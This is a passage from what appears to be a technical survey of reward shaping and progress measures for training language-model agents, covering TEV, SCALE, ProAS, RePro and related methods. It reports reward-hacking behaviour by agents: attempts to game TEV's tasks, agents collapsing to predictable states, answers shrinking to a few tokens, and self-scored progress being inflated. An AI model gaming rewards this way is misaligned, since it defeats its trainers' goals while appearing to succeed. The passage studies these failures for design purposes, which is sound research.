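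The probability is hard to estimate for agents that take many turns. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested the usual critic, a network that predicts the return. They took unfinished attempts, sampled several next actions and played each one out repeatedly to see which was best. The critic ranked the actions fairly well near the end of a task, but its rankings were close to chance far from the end.

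Their remedy, SCALE, also trains the critic to predict success and rewards the change in that prediction, with more weight when the predictions are reliable. The weight is the product of two measures of prediction quality, each between 0 and 1. If 20% of attempts succeed, always predicting 0.2 gives a mean squared error of 0.16. A predictor that is right on average and has an error of 0.12 removes a quarter of that, so both measures are 0.25 and the weight is only about 0.06. SCALE raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the methods Liu and colleagues compared it with. The critic predicts the success of the model being trained. By Setlur and colleagues' argument, a perfect predictor of this kind would add no new information where success is the only reward, so the gains probably come from better estimates.

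A learned probability also weakens the theoretical guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that the standard theorem assumes a fixed potential and doesn't directly cover one that training updates along with the policy. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential for formal proofs, which rises while the proof contains no errors and collapses at the first one. Because the true probability is unknown, the paper offers this potential as a guide to designing rewards, without a formal guarantee.

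### Tasks built backwards from the answer

A designer can avoid estimating progress by building tasks whose correct intermediate results are already known. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, do this for long computing tasks. One of their tasks asks an agent to build a clean database from six months of messy shop records. The program that creates it works as follows:

1. It generates a complete, correct set of customers, products and transactions.
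2. It writes these out as input files and checks that it can recover the original data from them.
3. It damages the files in ways that it records, for example by duplicating or removing entries.
4. It gives the agent the damaged files and a description of the required output, and keeps the correct data hidden as an answer key.

Progress, Φ, is a weighted sum of credits for milestones, such as a correct sales table. After every turn, a program compares the agent's files with the answer key and scores each milestone from 0 to 1. A milestone's credit is the lowest of its own score and the scores of the milestones it depends on. Suppose the sales table is 60% correct and the monthly totals, which depend on it, are all correct. The totals still get a credit of only 0.6. If each milestone has a weight of 0.2, the two together contribute 0.24 to Φ. If the agent then overwrites the sales table with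 garbage, both credits fall to zero and the agent loses the 0.24.

Before accepting a task, Hu and colleagues try 14 ways of gaming it, including empty output, copied input and attempts to find the hidden answers. Each must score zero on both the progress measure and the final test. Progress must also rise to 1 along a reference solution and fall when the agent undoes work. The progress scorer shares no code with the final test, so a bug in one doesn't automatically appear in the other. These checks rule out the 14 tricks, but an agent may still find others during training.

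The reward for an attempt is

R = 1[pass] + 0.25Φ(final state)

where 1[pass] is 1 if the agent submits work that passes the final test, and 0 otherwise. The second term is the sum of the changes in Φ over all turns, multiplied by 0.25, since Φ starts at zero. Extra edits that leave the files unchanged earn nothing.

### When every attempt fails

Many language-model agents learn, as the bug-fixing model did, by comparing several attempts at the same task. The group-relative method scores each attempt like this:

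advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of actions from attempts with a positive advantage. If only success is rewarded and every attempt in a group fails, all advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of p, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 24 attempts |
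|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

An untrained model with 27 billion parameters solved 3.2% of these tasks when given one attempt at each. On the shop database, Hu and colleagues examined 24 groups of eight attempts, some by the untrained model and some by a trained one. None of the 192 attempts passed, but Φ varied within every group. One agent built the complete database but reached its transcript's length limit before submitting it. It earned 0.25, whereas a success-only reward would have given it zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

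Hu and colleagues deliberately give up the shaping guarantee by keeping the potential at the end of an episode instead of setting it to zero. Otherwise, the shaping rewards in every failed attempt would add up to zero, and the failures would again be indistinguishable.

Their reward still ranks any successful attempt above any failed one, because success earns 1.25 and failure at most 0.25. On average, however, it can favor a less successful policy. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end at Φ = 0.9, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures end at Φ = 0.1. The average rewards are

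0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33

0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.27

so the first policy scores higher with half the success rate. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

### How small differences become large

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the weight on shaping rewards when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose four failed attempts earn shaping rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and these stay the same if the designer makes the shaping rewards 100 times smaller. A small weight therefore gives no protection against a bad shaping reward in such a group.

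Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how damaging this can be. Wang rewarded agents for getting better at predicting their next observation. The reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy, so it could add at most 0.1 to an attempt, compared with 10 for success in ALFWorld. All eleven runs that combined this reward with the usual division collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents' predictions became almost perfect and their success rate fell to nearly zero, because they had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. This is the opposite of the noisy-TV problem. Weights of 0.01 and 0.03 did no better than 0.1, but removing the division restored success to the level reached without the prediction reward.

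Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found the same effect with a penalty for long answers to mathematics problems. Among wrong answers, the shortest scored best. The model's accuracy fell from about 71.5% to an average of 8.0% over four runs, and its answers shrank to a few tokens. When the training program discarded every group whose attempts had all succeeded or all failed, accuracy rose to 75.4%.

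Yu's remedy discards the groups that Hu and colleagues want to learn from. They cite Wang's result and argue that their reward is safe because Φ measures exact progress towards a known answer. One of Yu's other tests gives this some support. In a single run, a reward that favored longer wrong answers caused no collapse, so the harm seems to depend on what the small differences encourage. But by the same argument, any flaw in Φ would have its full effect on the hardest tasks, where nearly every group consists of failures.

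### What the TEV experiments found

Hu and colleagues compared rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model and testing it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The model attempted each task five times.

| Reward in training | Average score | Solved per attempt | Solved at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
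| Success only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Success and Φ itself at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |
| Success and change in Φ | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |

With 18 tasks, the difference between 6% and 11% is one task. The average scores are more informative. They are better with either reward that uses Φ than with a reward for success alone, but they don't show whether it is better to reward the change in Φ or Φ itself. However, agents rewarded for Φ itself took longer and more often ran out of room before submitting, as expected when an agent can keep collecting reward by staying in a good state. Each training step also took 9.0 GPU-hours when rewarding the change in Φ, compared with 16.7 when rewarding success alone.

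A larger model with 27 billion parameters improved more. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 17% to 28%, the same as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. But the trained model's success rate per attempt was only 16%, compared with 28% for the other two. On 18 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, its success rate per attempt rose from 4% to 10%, while Claude Opus 5 reached 52%. These gains combine the effects of the new tasks and the new reward.

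### Subgoals that an agent can revisit

Ding and colleagues' method, ProAS, measures progress without an answer key. It collects successful attempts and merges them into a graph, whose points are states on the way to completing subgoals and whose arrows are the actions that connect them. An action in a new attempt is reasonable if it matches an arrow in the graph, and it advances the task if it also leads to a state that the agent hasn't yet visited in that attempt. Returning to an old state therefore never counts as progress, much as a best-so-far reward gives no credit for repeating earlier progress.

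ProAS uses these labels to adjust the advantages of the group-relative method. In a successful attempt, unreasonable actions get no credit. About 40% of the actions in a small model's successful attempts were unreasonable. In a failed attempt, each action's penalty is proportional to the number of steps from that action onward that didn't advance the task.

That rule can penalize a good action. Suppose a failed attempt has one step that advances the task and then four that don't. The number of wasted steps from each step to the end is 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, with an average of 2.8. The first two steps each get 1.43 times the usual penalty, although the first one was useful. A new route to the goal has a similar disadvantage, because its actions don't count as reasonable until the program has added them to the graph.

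Despite this, the method raised success rates by up to 16.7 percentage points when added to existing training methods, and training converged 1.12 to 2.44 times as fast. The best versions reached 94.3% in ALFWorld and 70.8% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Both environments have a small set of recognizable states, such as being in the kitchen with a clean cup. An agent working on a large software project would rarely reach a state that matches one from an earlier attempt.

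### Letting the agent judge its own progress

In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate its own progress. They first asked for an estimate before each action in WebShop, without any training. The success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for a DeepSeek model and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. In one case, the agent mistook an available color option for one it had already selected and estimated that the purchase was 80% complete.

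The estimates were more useful when the agent first saw example attempts that it had scored after learning how each one ended. Success then rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Part of this gain came from simply seeing examples, since examples with random progress scores gave 57.8% and 45.3%.

Their training method, RePro, applies the same idea. The agent completes an attempt, learns the result and then gives each step a progress score p between 0 and 1. The reward for a step is β(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ), where β sets its weight. The rewards add up to β times the difference between the last score and the first, so scoring a detour as progress and then as a setback adds no net reward. RePro also rewards the agent when the progress estimates it made while acting agree with the later scores.

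An agent that scores itself has an incentive to inflate its scores, since it could earn the full β on a failed attempt by rating its first step 0 and its last step 1. Two features of RePro reduce this risk. The agent assigns the scores after the outcome is known, and the policy update applies to the text it generated while acting, so training doesn't directly reinforce inflated scores. However, the same network produces both that text and the scores, so the scores can still drift during training.

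In WebShop, RePro raised the success rate by 5.82 to 11.57 percentage points over the baseline training method, depending on model size. It also improved results in ALFWorld and the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Learning from outcomes alone

Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, argue against rewarding intermediate steps. They leave the language model unchanged and train a controller for the agent's harness, the program around the model that decides what the model does next. The controller chooses among seven operations, such as retrieving information, drafting, checking, revising and submitting. Yi and Song restate the shaping theorem, then set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the quality of the final result.

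They object to bonuses for particular operations, such as checking. Like the earlier bonus for using a tool, these can make a needless step worthwhile. Without them, the controller learns to check only where checking tends to go with better results.

The controller learns from recorded attempts, each weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the attempt's quality minus the average for the same task, and β here controls how strongly the weights differ. With β = 0.1, an attempt 0.1 above the average has a weight of 2.72, and one 0.1 below has a weight of 0.37. Final quality rose by 18.2 percentage points on customer-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding. Each setting had only 20 test tasks, and the same procedure scored both training and test attempts, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well under that procedure.

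Yi and Song's reward is closer to TEV's than their argument suggests. They score the final result against several criteria and give partial credit, so two attempts that fall short can still receive different scores. TEV's total reward likewise depends only on the final state. If Yi and Song had scored results as pass or fail and every recorded attempt had failed, each A would have been zero and each weight 1, so the controller would have copied the recorded behavior.

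### Reading before editing

Suppose an agent reads ten files, one per turn, and then makes an edit that fixes a bug. A potential that depends on the files' contents stays the same for ten turns and rises on the eleventh. If training credits each turn only with its own change in potential, reading gets no reward, and the agent learns to start editing immediately. Hu and colleagues avoid this by crediting each turn with all the reward that follows it, without discounting. The ten turns of reading then share the credit for the edit, but ten turns of reading irrelevant files would get the same credit. Useful reading can be distinguished from irrelevant reading only by comparing many attempts.

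Rewarding information doesn't solve this if the reward counts only the information from the next step. Suppose a bug appears when two settings differ, and each is equally likely to be on or off. Reading both settings reveals whether the bug is present, which is 1 bit of information, but reading only one gives 0 bits. A log message that is right 60% of the time gives about 0.03 bits, so an agent rewarded only for the immediate gain will read the log message first.

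Wu and colleagues trained small models to choose tools, rewarding each call for its immediate gain in confidence about the answer, minus its cost. To test how far ahead credit must extend, they varied the discount factor, which determines how much credit an action receives for later gains. At 0, the models behaved like a planner that looks one step ahead. Between 0.5 and 0.7, they became more like the ideal planner. Somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, the reward stopped favoring wrong choices in any of the test situations. Models rewarded only for the final outcome also behaved much like the ideal planner.

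### A refactoring that first breaks the tests

A programmer who reorganizes a program often breaks it before it works again. Suppose the program passes 18 of 20 tests, then 4, then all 20. The changes in Φ are −0.7 and +0.8, which add up to +0.1, the same as for a small patch that fixes the two failing tests directly.

The risk is that the agent stops halfway. If it finishes the rewrite 80% of the time and otherwise leaves 4 tests passing, its average reward from Φ is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = −0.06, so it does better to leave the program alone. If passing every test earns 1 point and the change in Φ has a weight of 0.25, the average reward for the rewrite is about 0.79, which makes it worth trying. A best-so-far reward would ignore the temporary drop, but it would also not penalize the agent for leaving the program broken.

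Temporary setbacks also complicate measurements of how well agents act. Zhu and colleagues judged each programming step by the share of tests passed, so a useful change that temporarily broke tests counted as a mistake. This can't fully explain the decline they found in step quality, because quality also declined in FrozenLake, a small grid game where a program can calculate the exact value of every move. There the trained agent chose better than the original in only 42.8% of situations. But it was better at recovering from mistakes. After an inserted mistake, it succeeded 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the original.

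Rewarding the exact value of each move in FrozenLake made the agents more reliable when they had few turns. On a tool-calling benchmark, where nobody can calculate those values, two methods that estimate credit for individual steps did about as well as rewarding outcomes alone.

### Research with no known end state

All of these measures are hardest to apply when nobody knows what the finished work looks like. Hu and colleagues exclude open-ended tasks that ask an agent to improve something, because such tasks have no answer key. A researcher testing a new hypothesis also has no reference answer, so progress can't be measured by how much more probable that answer becomes.

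One substitute is to reward the agent for becoming more certain, but this can discourage it from checking its own results. Suppose two explanations are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A flawed experiment then makes the agent 90% confident in the wrong one. Its uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so it earns 0.53. If it later discovers the flaw and returns to even odds, it loses 0.53. The total reward is zero, as it should be, but the agent would have earned more by never checking the experiment.

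*InfoPO* (2026) measures whether an observation affects the agent's next action, which requires no reference answer. It compares the probability of that action with and without the latest observation, and the reward is the average change in log-probability. A repeated search should earn little, because the earlier result is still in the transcript. The paper reports that high scores occur mostly on steps relevant to the task. But a convincing false result can change the next action as much as a true one, and InfoPO relies on an outcome reward to correct this. In open-ended research, that reward may not be available until someone has checked the findings.
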